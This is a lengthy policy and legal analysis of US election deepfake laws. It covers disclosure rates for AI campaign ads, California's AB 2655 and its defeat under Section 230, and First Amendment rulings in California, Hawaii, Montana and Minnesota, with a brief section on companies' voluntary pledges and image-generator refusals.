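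Even in states with a law, some AI content may not be covered. The Wesleyan count includes videos that use AI only to replace stock footage, such as a handshake between two people who don't exist, and most laws do not cover such images. Other ads ran before the pre-election period that the law covers, were too obviously fake for a reasonable person to believe, or qualified as satire. Federal candidates may also be exempt if other states interpret their laws as Michigan does.

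Two Texas ads illustrate several of these gaps. On 21 January 2026 John Cornyn, a Republican senator seeking re-election, posted an AI video that showed a rival, Wesley Hunt, as a "show dog", with no disclosure, according to The Texas Tribune. But the state's deepfake law applies only in the 30 days before an election, the primary was 41 days away, and no reasonable viewer would have thought the video was real. Later that year Ken Paxton's Senate campaign ran a far more serious fake, in which the Democrat James Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers an invented monologue about God and gender. Texas bans certain deepfakes rather than requiring labels, so a label would not have decided whether that ad was legal.

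The percentage also depends on how the project finds ads. Its researchers follow news reports, search for ads with AI disclaimers, and watch for signs of AI in the ads they already track. They can easily find labelled ads but may miss skilfully made unlabelled ones, so the true share of AI ads without a label is probably above 70%. The share that broke a law could be much lower.

A non-compliance rate would count only the ads that legally needed a label. Suppose that 66 of the 220 videos had a label, and the law required one on 60 of those 66. If the law required a label on 80 videos in total, then 20 were in breach, a rate of 25%. If it required one on 160, then 100 were in breach, or about 63%. In both cases, 70% of the 220 videos had no label.

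Some of the unlabelled ads look like violations. In New York, Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, ran an ad in which AI versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, have a conversation that makes both look bad. Small text identifies Blakeman's campaign as the sponsor throughout, but the ad never mentions AI. Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, reports that New York law requires ads like this to disclose their use of AI, and that the state Democratic Party complained to the Board of Elections in August. That complaint brings the known total for 2026 to at least ten, in five states.

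Braun's campaign corrected its ad within two days of the first broadcast, but Blakeman's was still unlabelled in late September, weeks after the complaint. Both men were running for governor, with reporters watching and an opponent who knew the law, so publicity and a disclosure statute are evidently not always enough to get an ad labelled.

A national rule would make figures like Wesleyan's easier to interpret, because researchers could estimate non-compliance by counting the unlabelled ads that depict a candidate, wherever they ran. In October 2026 Representative Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat, proposed such a rule, which would require a disclaimer or a standard "AI" symbol on simulated or altered video and audio of candidates.

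## Removal of deepfakes by online platforms

No American election deepfake law is known to have made a platform take down a deepfake during the 2024 campaign, and platforms relied on their own rules for any they removed. California's AB 2655, the only statute that would have required platforms to remove deepfakes, took effect eight weeks after the vote, and a federal judge later ruled that federal law overrides it. Most of the other state laws allowed injunctions against the person behind a deepfake, but no candidate is known to have won one.

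### What AB 2655 would have required

California's *Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024* (AB 2655) applied to websites and apps with at least a million Californian users in the previous year. These included social networks, video sites, search engines and advertising networks.

A platform had to give California residents an easy way to report deceptive content, and had to respond to each report within 36 hours, describing what it had done about the post. If the post met the law's conditions, the platform had to remove or label it as soon as it determined this, and no later than 72 hours after the report.

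The removal duty covered deepfakes of candidates that were likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances, and deepfakes of elections officials and elected officials that were likely to undermine confidence in a result. It applied for 120 days before an election and, for content about elections officials, for 60 days afterwards. A platform had to remove a post only if it knew that the post met these conditions or recklessly disregarded the possibility. After removing a post, it also had to remove identical or very similar copies that it found or that someone reported.

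Platforms only had to label other deceptive content, with a notice such as "This video has been manipulated and is not authentic." The labeling rule applied from six months before an election and covered, for example, a flattering fake of a candidate or a fake video of a voting machine. Satire and parody were exempt from both the removal and labeling rules.

A candidate or official who had reported a post could sue if the platform did not answer in time or if they disagreed with its decision. The attorney general, district attorneys and city attorneys could sue without reporting anything first. Plaintiffs could win only a court order to comply, not damages or a fine, and they needed "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Nobody could sue under the act over a wrongly removed post, so a cautious platform would have had good reason to delete doubtful posts.

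The 72-hour limit was much shorter than the state investigations of 2026, but still long for the end of a campaign. If someone reported a deepfake on the Sunday before a Tuesday election, the platform could still have been reviewing it when the polls closed.

The law also left out most small races, where reporters are least likely to notice a deepfake. It defined a candidate as someone running for president, vice-president, Congress or state office, so a fake of a newcomer running for mayor or county supervisor would not have qualified for removal.

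Content reviewers at X would have had three days to classify a video, which could be hard even when the video was famous. On the day he signed the bill, Governor Gavin Newsom indicated that it made Christopher Kohls' Harris parody illegal, although the act exempts parody. According to *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), the state's lawyers later refused to tell the court whether the video was "materially deceptive content" under AB 2839, which defines the term almost identically, and said only that one could argue it either way.

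### How the law stayed out of use

The legislature wrote in the act's opening findings that "California is entering its first-ever generative artificial intelligence (AI) election", but it did not pass the act as an urgent measure, so the act did not take effect in time for that election. The table shows what happened next.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 September 2024 | Governor signs AB 2655; Kohls sues the same day |
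| 5 November 2024 | Election day; the law is not yet in effect |
| 1 January 2025 | The law takes effect |
| 3 January 2025 | Judge John Mendez suspends enforcement, with both sides' agreement |
| 25 June 2025 | Mendez extends the suspension to 25 October |
| 5 August 2025 | Mendez rules that Section 230 overrides the law |
| 28 August 2025 | State agrees not to enforce the law against other platforms |
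| 19 September 2025 | State appeals |
| 3 November 2026 | Midterm elections; the state still cannot enforce the law |

Based on the suspension dates in Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*, the state could have enforced AB 2655 for at most two days, neither during the 2024 campaign.

The August agreement was necessary because the judgment protected only the two platforms that had sued, X and the video site Rumble. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025), the attorney general and secretary of state promised not to enforce the law against any other provider of an "interactive computer service". The order names Facebook, Instagram and YouTube as examples.

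The agreement binds the two state officials, but it seems to leave a small gap because the act also lets candidates and local prosecutors sue, and they were not parties to the case. In theory, a candidate could have sued Facebook under AB 2655 during the 2026 midterms, but to win, the candidate would have had to persuade another judge to reject Mendez's reasoning.

### Why Section 230 overrode it

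According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024* (2024), two trial courts suggested in the early 1990s that an internet company that moderated its users' posts at all could be liable for defamatory ones, which gave companies a reason not to moderate. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which bars treating a platform as the "publisher or speaker" of what someone else posts. Section 230 also protects platforms that remove objectionable material and bars liability under inconsistent state laws.

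AB 2655 conflicts with Section 230, which bars treating platforms as the publishers of their users' posts. Publishers decide what to print and what to leave out, and a newspaper can be liable for a defamatory letter because it chose to print it. AB 2655 holds platforms responsible for the same kind of choice by letting someone sue them for leaving a post up.

Mendez reached this conclusion by applying three conditions from an earlier decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Section 230 applies if the defendant provides an interactive computer service, the claim treats it as a publisher, and the information came from someone else. Nobody disputed that X and Rumble met the first and last conditions. On the second, Mendez held that removing posts is plainly publishing, and that adding a label resembles editing because it changes how a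 post appears. The reporting system existed only to support removal and labelling, so he held that Section 230 barred that requirement too. He also found that the requirement conflicted with a separate part of Section 230, which protects companies that give users tools for restricting objectionable material.

The judge concluded that no part of AB 2655 could remain in force on its own. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) permanently bars the state from enforcing the act against X and Rumble. Because the judge decided the case under Section 230, he did not rule on whether the act also violated the First Amendment.

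Mendez also accepted that compliance would be "nearly impossible", partly because the 2026 elections would involve at least 866 candidates whose words and actions a platform would have to know about. That number is misleading because X's breakdown includes 539 county and city clerks, whom the act protects as elections officials and not as candidates, and assumes only two candidates for most offices. But compliance would still have been difficult. X receives about 170 billion posts a year, and its users filed more than 224 million reports in the first half of 2024. Few of those reports would have concerned Californian deepfakes, but X would have had to find the ones that did within 36 hours.

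The ruling followed a warning from the Senate committee, which said in July 2024 that the bill was "likely to face challenge on these grounds". The bill's author, Assemblymember Marc Berman, agreed to remove a provision that made losing platforms pay the other side's legal fees, hoping that a law offering only court orders would be safer from legal challenge. The committee noted that courts had not settled whether Section 230 blocks such orders, although California's supreme court had held that it can block them.

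Berman also dropped a requirement that platforms keep for five years every post they blocked or labelled, and show it to researchers on request. The committee had objected that this might violate users' privacy. If the law had operated, the requirement would have given researchers a direct record of what platforms removed under it, which they lack for voluntary removals.

### California's appeal

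California has asked the Ninth Circuit to reinstate the law (No. 25-6138). According to MediaPost's *California To Court*, the state's main claim is that Section 230 does not prevent states from requiring platforms to remove certain material. X's brief quotes three arguments for this claim.

- **Platforms would have no choice to make.** If a reported deepfake meets the definition, the platform must remove or label it whatever it thinks of the post. California argues that a company with no editorial discretion is not acting as a publisher. X replies that someone still has to judge whether a post meets the definition, and that taking away a platform's discretion over users' posts is exactly what Section 230 forbids.
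- **Platforms would not have to monitor posts.** They could wait for users to report them. X points to the rule on copies, which requires a platform to identify and remove reposts of anything it has already taken down. It adds that monitoring is only one of the publishing activities that Section 230 protects.
- **The duty comes from the statute.** On this view, a platform would face a penalty for disobeying the law and not for a publishing decision. X replies that the same is true of every statute, and that the Ninth Circuit has applied Section 230 to claims under statutes before.

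The third argument is the weakest, because it would let a state avoid Section 230 simply by passing a law. The second is more persuasive, since AB 2655 did not require platforms to search for new deepfakes, but earlier Ninth Circuit rulings protect a platform's decisions about removal whether or not it has to monitor content. The first depends on how much judgment the definition leaves to platforms, and the state's uncertainty about the Harris video suggests that it leaves a lot. California will probably lose unless the court narrows its own precedents. The state's full argument may be stronger than X's quotations from it, since X had an incentive to choose the least persuasive lines.

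X and the other challengers filed their answers on 11 March 2026. A week later, the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF) and two other groups filed a brief supporting them, which WLF's *The Babylon Bee v. Bonta* (2026) describes. That is the latest known filing, and the court does not appear to have ruled yet.

If the appeals court overturns the judgment, the state's promise not to enforce the law ends automatically. But the law might not stay in force for long. In Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), Rumble and several creators of political content ask the court to strike the law down on free-speech grounds even if Section 230 does not apply.

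In a separate case against Meta, a Ninth Circuit panel held in August that a platform cannot immediately appeal when a lower court rejects its Section 230 defence (Cope, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*). A platform that loses this argument early may now have to go through a long and expensive lawsuit before it can appeal. The ruling does not affect the appeal over AB 2655, which followed a final judgment.

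### What companies promised to do voluntarily

In February 2024, 27 technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, signed an accord on deceptive AI election content at a security conference in Munich. They made eight commitments, including to develop tools to prevent and detect such content, respond to it on their platforms, and tell the public what they were doing. The commitment to respond mentions labels, context and enforcing policies to limit the spread of deepfakes, but sets no deadline and does not specifically require removal.

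The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) checked what the companies said they had done. They had three opportunities to report: a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, an update for the accord's website that September, and a request from the Brennan Center in December. On average, their responses covered about two thirds of the eight commitments. Only six companies responded all three times. One was ElevenLabs, whose software a magician hired by Steve Kramer had used to clone Biden's voice. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert to any attempt to manipulate the platform", but described no specific measures.

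These results measure the companies' reporting rather than their conduct. The Brennan Center accepted their claims without verifying them, and the accord gave outsiders no way to audit them. Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve* adds that the accord had no concrete benchmarks. It compares the accord unfavourably with the Santa Clara Principles, existing standards under which platforms publish how often they enforce their rules and how accurate their automated decisions are. Without such figures, nobody can say how many election deepfakes the companies removed in the United States.

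In April 2024 Meta announced that it would label more AI content and, from July, stop removing videos solely because they had been manipulated. It would still remove posts that broke its other rules, such as its ban on voter interference. X's policy prohibited manipulated media that was likely to deceive people and cause harm, and allowed the company to label or remove it. But X's owner, Elon Musk, had shared the Harris parody without saying it was a parody.

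### Refusals by image generators

AI companies could also prevent deepfakes by refusing to generate them. OpenAI reported that it had rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of the major-party candidates in the month before the election.

The number of deceptive images prevented must be much smaller than the number of requests refused. Many requests would have been for jokes or flattering portraits, one person may have tried many times, and anyone the tool refused could use another program. Still, refusals may have been the most effective voluntary measure, because they applied to everyone who used the tool and did not depend on anyone noticing a fake.

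Outside testers found the safeguards easy to bypass. In February 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, tried election-related prompts on Midjourney, ChatGPT, DreamStudio and Microsoft's Image Creator, and got past the protections 41% of the time, according to GZERO Media's *AI election safeguards aren't great*. OpenAI, Microsoft and DreamStudio's maker, Stability AI, signed the accord that same month, so the test shows the state of their safeguards at the start, not whether they kept their promises. Midjourney did not sign. In September 2026, ahead of the next national election, *The Second AI Election* (Norden and Harris, 2026) reported that tests of six popular AI models had also found their election safeguards easy to bypass.

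### Whether the threat of legislation shaped company policy

Any American removals and refusals in 2024 appear to have resulted from companies' voluntary policies. But companies might have adopted those policies partly to avoid stricter laws, in which case legislators had some influence even without an enforceable statute.

The Munich accord cannot have been a response to AB 2655 itself. The earliest version of the bill dates from 14 February 2024, the same week the companies signed, and 27 companies could hardly have negotiated an agreement within days. They could have been responding to the election deepfake laws that five states already had and many more were considering.

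European law may also have influenced platforms' policies in the United States. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which sponsored AB 2655, told the Senate committee that the companies covered by the bill already had similar duties under the European Union's Digital Services Act and could comply using existing tools. A company that builds a reporting or labelling system for Europe may well use it in America too. If so, some of the American policies that looked voluntary were partly a result of European regulation.

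The best evidence of political pressure is in the Brennan Center's response rates. About 85% of the companies gave at least some information to Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee. Fewer than half sent an update to the accord's own website, and only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. Companies were evidently more willing to explain themselves to a senator than to the public, but this does not establish that political pressure led them to remove more deepfakes.

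## Free-speech challenges in the courts

Federal judges have ruled against California, Hawaii and Montana every time they have considered whether those states' election deepfake laws violate the First Amendment. Minnesota's law remains in force, but only because its challengers waited too long or could not show that it threatened them. No appeals court appears to have decided whether a state may ban election deepfakes or require labels on them. The ruling against California's platform law, AB 2655, was based on Section 230, not free speech.

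### How California lost

Christopher Kohls sued on 17 September 2024, the day the governor signed AB 2839. His first exhibit was the governor's post about the Harris parody, which probably helped show that the law threatened him. Kohls asked for a preliminary injunction on 18 September, the state replied on 23 September, and Judge John Mendez ruled on 2 October without a hearing (Pollard 2025, *Kohls v. Bonta*).

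Mendez found in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) that the law probably violated the First Amendment because it restricted too much speech and forced people to add words to their own. The order left in force only a rule on audio-only deepfakes that candidates make of themselves. Mendez combined Kohls's suit with one filed by the Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, and Kelly Chang Rickert, another humorist.

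The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California issued its final decision in *Kohls v. Bonta* on 29 August 2025. Both sides agreed that AB 2839 had to pass at least strict scrutiny because it regulated political speech based on its content. Judge Mendez found that the law also favoured certain viewpoints and speakers. It banned deepfakes likely to harm a candidate but not those likely to help one. Candidates could post labelled deepfakes of themselves, and broadcasters could air labelled deepfakes, but an ordinary person could not make a serious deepfake lawful by labelling it.

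California did show a compelling interest. Mendez accepted that deepfakes put elections at risk, citing the Biden robocall and research presented by the state's expert, R. Michael Alvarez, which suggested that deepfakes can confuse people and lead some not to vote.

The state lost because it also had to use the least restrictive means of protecting that interest. Mendez named several ways to restrict less speech:

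- Candidates could use existing laws on defamation, privacy and copyright.
- The state could punish only false speech that actually obstructs, coerces or intimidates voters.
- It could ban only provable falsehoods about matters such as when and where to vote.
- It could allow lawsuits only by candidates whom the false speech had actually harmed.
- It could rely on fact-checking, pay for public education about AI, or set up committees to combat false election content.

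California, not Kohls, had the burden of proof. The state had to prove that these alternatives would fail, and Mendez found no substantial evidence that they would. That burden largely decided the case, since nobody has much evidence about how well either deepfake laws or their alternatives work.

Several of the alternatives would do little to help a candidate in the last days of a campaign. A defamation suit would probably not finish before the vote. Mendez cited Community Notes, the corrections that users write on X, as a solution already in use, but the notes do not appear on television ads or mailers. A law limited to lies about voting would have covered the Biden robocall but not the apparent fakes of Mark Walker.

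Mendez also objected to letting anyone who received a covered deepfake sue for damages and legal fees, even when the defendant had only reposted it. He thought this would invite malicious lawsuits, which could frighten people out of lawful speech.

Finally, Mendez found the law too vague. It covered material "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's electoral prospects, but the same video can hurt a candidate with some voters and help with others. He gave the example of a satirical deepfake in which a candidate calls for open borders, which might please the candidate's supporters and alienate everyone else. The state refused to say whether the law covered the Harris video, and he took this as a sign that ordinary people could not tell either.

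### Why the parody label failed

California mainly defended AB 2839 against the satirists by arguing that the law did not ban parody. The law did not cover parody that no reasonable person would believe, and it allowed more convincing parody that carried the required notice.

Mendez rejected the first part of this defence because people had thought the plaintiffs' satire was real. The state itself had argued in 2024 that a voter could have believed the Harris video. Parody imitates its subject, so a good AI parody will often look or sound authentic in some respect.

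Mendez rejected the notice because it forced satirists to change their work, saying that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke." He also objected to its size. The text would often have filled the whole screen at the size the law required, and he cited an earlier decision that a warning covering 20% of an advertisement was too burdensome.

California asked Mendez to apply exacting scrutiny, a more lenient test that courts use for campaign-finance disclosure. Under that test, a requirement only has to be substantially related to a sufficiently important government interest. He refused, partly because a humorist's video is creative work and partly because the Ninth Circuit applies strict scrutiny to laws that compel non-commercial speech.

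The state also offered to give up the rule on text size. Mendez replied that this would leave a law that required a label on satire but not on serious deepfakes, which could do more harm. As the legislature wrote AB 2839, only the labels for satirists and candidates would remain without the ban. Mendez therefore struck down the whole law, including the audio rule he had spared in 2024.

Judge Mendez's 2024 injunction stopped California from enforcing nearly all of AB 2839 against anyone, but his final order in 2025 protects only the named plaintiffs. The final order is probably narrower because in June 2025 the Supreme Court limited federal judges' power to protect people who are not part of a case. In theory, California could still enforce AB 2839 against another satirist, but that person could cite Mendez's ruling and would very probably win.

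### Hawaii's label requirement

On 30 January 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii permanently barred state officials from enforcing Hawaii's Act 191, even though the law let anyone distribute a deepfake if it carried a label (*Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The law would have begun to apply to that year's elections three days later.

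The Babylon Bee had sued alongside Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident who wanted to post AI images of the governor, Josh Green. One would show him holding a sign reading "Satire and parody require labels". Neither plaintiff was willing to add a label.

The act covered realistic depictions of things people had not said or done, if they appeared in an "advertisement" about a candidate or ballot issue. But an "advertisement" did not have to be paid for, and the state's lawyer conceded that a private message to one person could count. The act also covered anything made with "digital technology", which could include a trivial edit to a photograph. In election years it applied for about nine months, from early February until the general election in November.

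Like Mendez, Park found that the state had a compelling interest but had not used the least restrictive means. The legislature's records did not show that it had considered any alternatives. The state had also conceded that much of what Act 191 restricted was already defamation. The state meant this as a reason to uphold the act, but Park treated it as a sign that existing law might be enough.

Mendez had criticised California's law for favouring a viewpoint. Park disagreed, and did not think Act 191 favoured one on its face, because it covered material that might change votes in either direction. But she expected one-sided enforcement, because nobody would sue over a deepfake that won them votes. In Oregon, a rival's consultant filed the complaint about Brooke West's flattering pictures of herself, which suggests that Park underestimated how willing opposing campaigns would be to complain.

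Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, welcomes the decision as a victory for satire against an overly broad law. A legislature could fix the breadth fairly easily by defining "advertisement" as something a campaign pays for, exempting private messages and shortening the period. Park's finding about alternatives is a much greater obstacle, because any state can pay for voter education or publish corrections. If other courts accept that these are good enough, almost no election deepfake law will pass strict scrutiny, however carefully it is written.

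### Minnesota's law and the problem of standing

Minnesota's law bans covered deepfakes even if they are labelled and makes no exception for satire, so it looks at least as vulnerable as California's. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, challenged it in September 2024. The trial judge refused a preliminary injunction in January 2025, and the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, upheld that decision on 9 February 2026.

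Franson lost her bid for an injunction because she waited 16 months after the law passed to ask for it. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) quotes Chief Judge Steven Colloton as writing that her delay undercut the "sense of urgency that ordinarily accompanies a motion for preliminary relief". In California, Kohls asked for an injunction the day after the governor signed the bill.

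Kohls lost because he lacked standing, which requires a person who sues to show a real or imminent injury. The courts concluded that Minnesota's law did not threaten him because he labels his videos as parody and the law covers only material that a reasonable person would believe to be real.

This requirement means that satirists who challenge a deepfake law have to argue that a reasonable person might take their jokes for real. The Babylon Bee did so successfully in Hawaii by citing occasions when readers and fact-checkers had treated its stories as real news. Park had to decide only whether the law arguably covered the plaintiffs' plans. She also noted that the state had never promised not to enforce it against them, and that candidates and voters' organisations could sue as well.

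X separately sued Minnesota, arguing among other things that Section 230 overrides the law. In December 2025 the court held that X lacked standing to make that claim.

The courts did not uphold Minnesota's law on the merits in either case. The Eighth Circuit decided only that the state could keep enforcing it while the lawsuit continued, and Franson could still win despite her delay. No ruling on the merits seems to have followed, so the ban stayed in force through the 2026 midterms.

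### The Montana mailers

The Montana case was unusual because the people who sued had already faced complaints under the law. Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, ran a political committee called Accountability in State Government. Before the 2026 primary, it sent mailers that used altered pictures to attack several legislative candidates.

Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represented both Bartel and Kohls, describes the images in *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026). Some showed candidates with pride flags and badges displaying their preferred pronouns, to represent bills they had supported. Another showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a petrol pump, in reference to a vote to raise fuel taxes. According to Kiowa County Press' *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law*, the flags and badges were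 added to real photographs, and the candidates who complained included Jennifer Carlson and Eric Albus.

In the 60 days before an election, Montana's law applied to AI content about a candidate or party that was meant to damage their reputation or otherwise mislead voters, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). The law allowed such content if it was labeled. The bill's sponsor, Janet Ellis, defended it on that ground in KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court*: "It doesn't prohibit that from going up. It just requires disclosure."

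Three complaints about the mailers had been pending for months when Chris Gallus, the state official who enforces the law, tried to settle the dispute. Just before the court hearing on 21 August, he stated that the mailers were satire and that he would dismiss the complaints, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*. Bartel's lawyers accused the state of trying to avoid a ruling.

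On 16 September, 48 days before the general election, Judge Susan Watters granted a preliminary injunction, finding the law probably unconstitutional. Lutey reports that she considered Bartel's fear of prosecution reasonable because of the earlier complaints and Gallus's actions. One ground for the ruling was viewpoint discrimination, according to *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies* (Manney, 2026), an opinion article on a conservative website. That fits the wording of the law, which singled out attempts to injure a candidate's reputation.

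The order protects only Bartel and his committee, so other Montana campaigns still had to label their deepfakes that autumn. It is preliminary, and Watters could change her mind after a full hearing. But the order suggests that enforcing one of these laws can endanger the law, because a complaint gives the accused standing to sue, which Kohls never had in Minnesota.

### The states' best arguments

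California compared deceptive deepfakes to fraud, which the First Amendment does not protect. Someone who fakes a candidate's confession to win votes is lying to gain something, as a fraudster does. Mendez answered that fraud requires a victim who relied on the lie and was harmed by it, while AB 2839 required only that harm be likely. He relied on a 2012 Supreme Court ruling, in the case of a man who lied about receiving a military medal, that even deliberate lies can be protected speech.

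A legislature could require proof that a deepfake deceived voters and changed their votes. That would make the comparison to fraud much stronger, but the law would be nearly useless because ballots are secret and voters may not know what persuaded them.

Justifying these laws by the harm to the person depicted might work better. The Montana Legislature's *An Act Regulating the Use of Deepfakes in Election Communications* compares a deepfake to forcing someone to say or do something on video. A group supporting California compared AB 2839 to laws against impersonating officials and using someone's likeness without permission, though it admitted that AB 2839 went further. Under this approach, the victim is the candidate, so nobody has to prove how anyone voted. It would justify a law that lets only the person depicted sue, as in New Hampshire, but not one about deepfakes of ballots or voting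 machines.

The argument for labels is that they give voters more information and leave the speaker free to publish. This argument is more persuasive for ordinary attack ads than for satire, because a label would ruin a joke but would only make a false accusation less convincing. Mendez criticised AB 2839 for failing to require labels on deceptive material in general. Five months later, Park struck down a law that did require such labels, though she had several other objections to it.

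The states also argued that corrections come too late. Alvarez said that deepfakes are realistic, "sticky" and quick to spread. In Hawaii, the plaintiffs' expert, Christopher Lucas, replied that the same is true of written misinformation, and that studies find crowd-sourced fact-checking reduces its spread. Alvarez agreed that people with better media literacy are more likely to recognise a deepfake, but said that teaching media literacy would take more resources than a ban. Park held that a state may not restrict speech to save effort.

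The states have a stronger case in the last few days before a vote, especially in small races. A school board candidate who learns of a fake recording on Sunday night may have no way to reach the people who heard it before Tuesday. Media literacy lessons will not help if the recording is convincing enough. This argument supports a law that applies for a week or two, but the laws in California and Hawaii applied for months.

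It also assumes that a law works faster than a correction, but enforcement by prosecutors and agencies is slower. The Kipp complaint in Colorado took more than three months to reach a ruling, while publicity worked more quickly in the Braun and Walker cases. A deepfake law can help before the vote mainly by persuading people to label deepfakes or not make them, and the states had little evidence that this happens.

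### Which features failed and which remain untested

The table lists the main features that judges criticised in California and Hawaii, with an example of a state law that lacks each one.

| Criticised feature | Objection | Law without it |
|---|---|---|
| Covers only deepfakes that harm a candidate (California) | Favours one viewpoint | Indiana |
| Depends on a likely or possible effect on votes (both) | Too vague | Indiana |
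| Requires a label on satire (both) | Forces satirists to change their message | Delaware |
| Lets people sue who suffered no harm (both) | Encourages malicious or one-sided lawsuits | New Hampshire |
| Covers private messages (Hawaii) | Restricts too much speech | Indiana |
| Exempts some speakers, such as broadcasters (both) | Treats speakers unequally | Texas |

Indiana's law avoids most of these problems. It covers both flattering and hostile alterations, but only in paid communications. Its main weakness is that it does not exempt satire. The Montana mailers resemble Mike Braun's ad, since both altered real photographs to show people holding objects they had never held. Braun complied with Indiana's law instead of challenging it, so no court has decided whether he had to comply.

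A law that requires AI labels on paid political ads and fully exempts satire probably has the best chance of surviving a court challenge. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a requirement that political ads identify their sponsors, using the more lenient test that California wanted. A state could argue that an AI label is a similar disclosure. The comparison is imperfect because a sponsor's name identifies the speaker, while an AI label casts doubt on the message. Mendez and Park would probably still apply strict scrutiny.

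The outright bans in Texas and Minnesota are more likely to fail if a judge rules on the merits, because requiring labels is an obvious alternative that restricts less speech. Their best defence is that they require intent, so they do not punish honest mistakes. But both bans cover attempts to influence an election, which is the purpose of most political speech.

A shorter window does not seem to be enough for a law to survive a court challenge, since Montana's was only 60 days. No judge appears to have ruled on a law that applies only in the last days of a campaign, or on a deepfake law limited to lies about how to vote. Mendez suggested this last kind of law as a possible alternative. It would be the safest choice, but it would not cover most political deepfakes.

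### How many of the laws courts have tested

Of the twenty states with election deepfake laws on election day 2024, only California and Hawaii appear to have had a court decide whether those laws violate the First Amendment, and both states lost. Minnesota's law has been challenged without such a decision. In the newest challenge, The Babylon Bee asked a federal court in August to block New Mexico's label requirement (*Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Supporting Memorandum*, 2026).

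Montana passed its law in 2025, so it belongs to the larger group of 31 states that had such laws by July 2026. That makes three of 31, still about one in ten. Vermont may be a fourth, since a federal judge blocked the state's investigation of Hank Poitras after he challenged its new law.

| Law | Challengers | Latest known step | Did the court consider free speech? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Kohls, Babylon Bee, Rickert | Permanent injunction, August 2025 | Yes |
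| Hawaii Act 191 | Babylon Bee, O'Brien | Permanent injunction, January 2026 | Yes |
| Montana SB 25 | Bartel and his committee | Preliminary injunction, September 2026 | Yes, provisionally |
| Minnesota | Kohls, Franson | Appeals court refused an injunction, February 2026 | No |
| Minnesota | X | No standing for the Section 230 claim, December 2025 | No |
| New Mexico HB 182 | Babylon Bee | Asked for an injunction, August 2026 | Not at that stage |

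These results do not mean courts would strike down all the remaining laws. Challengers choose which laws to attack and have good reason to start with the broadest. Two legal groups, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute and Alliance Defending Freedom, brought most of the cases, often for the same satirists.

California, Hawaii and Montana are also in the Ninth Circuit, whose precedents make compelled labels especially hard to defend. Four other states from the original twenty are in the same circuit: Arizona, Idaho, Oregon and Washington. Their laws are probably the most exposed to challenge. Judges in Michigan, Indiana or Colorado do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit and could treat labels more leniently.

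The Ninth Circuit could soon rule on the free-speech argument in the appeal over AB 2655, though it may decide the case on other grounds. A ruling on free speech would bind every federal trial court in the circuit, unlike the rulings by Mendez, Park and Watters.

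## Whether the laws deterred lawful speech

Kelly Chang Rickert, a California lawyer and blogger who challenged AB 2839 alongside Christopher Kohls, swore that the state's new election deepfake laws kept her from sharing several political AI parodies in 2024. Mary Franson, a Minnesota state representative, said her state's ban deterred her too. But Kohls and the Babylon Bee, the best-known satirists to sue, kept publishing without the label California required, so the chilling effect on professional satirists was probably small. It may have been larger among ordinary people and minor candidates, but it is hard to count the posts people decided not to make.

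### How an unenforced law can deter

A weakly enforced law could deter harmless posts more than serious deception, because someone sharing a joke has little to gain from it. Suppose a post carries a one in 1,000 chance of a lawsuit that would cost $20,000 to defend, for an expected cost of $20. A campaign that hopes to gain $5,000 from a deceptive advertisement would ignore that risk, but someone sharing a meme with a few hundred followers might decide not to post it.

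The threat of a lawsuit can deter speakers even if they would win. In 2014 the Eighth Circuit struck down an older Minnesota law against false statements about ballot questions, writing that "the real potential damage is done at the time a complaint is filed". *Plaintiffs' Response to Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment on AB 2655* (2025) quotes that ruling in a challenge to the California law. The risk of being sued was especially hard to estimate under AB 2839, because anyone who saw a post could sue.

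Vague terms make the risk even harder to judge. In their *Verified Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024), the Babylon Bee and Rickert listed material that AB 2839 might or might not have covered, including a Republican compilation of Democrats denying election results and the fabricated image of Taylor Swift endorsing Trump. Satirists also cannot easily predict what a "reasonable person" will believe. USA Today consulted fifteen sources before confirming that a Babylon Bee story about a court overturning Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's death was satire.

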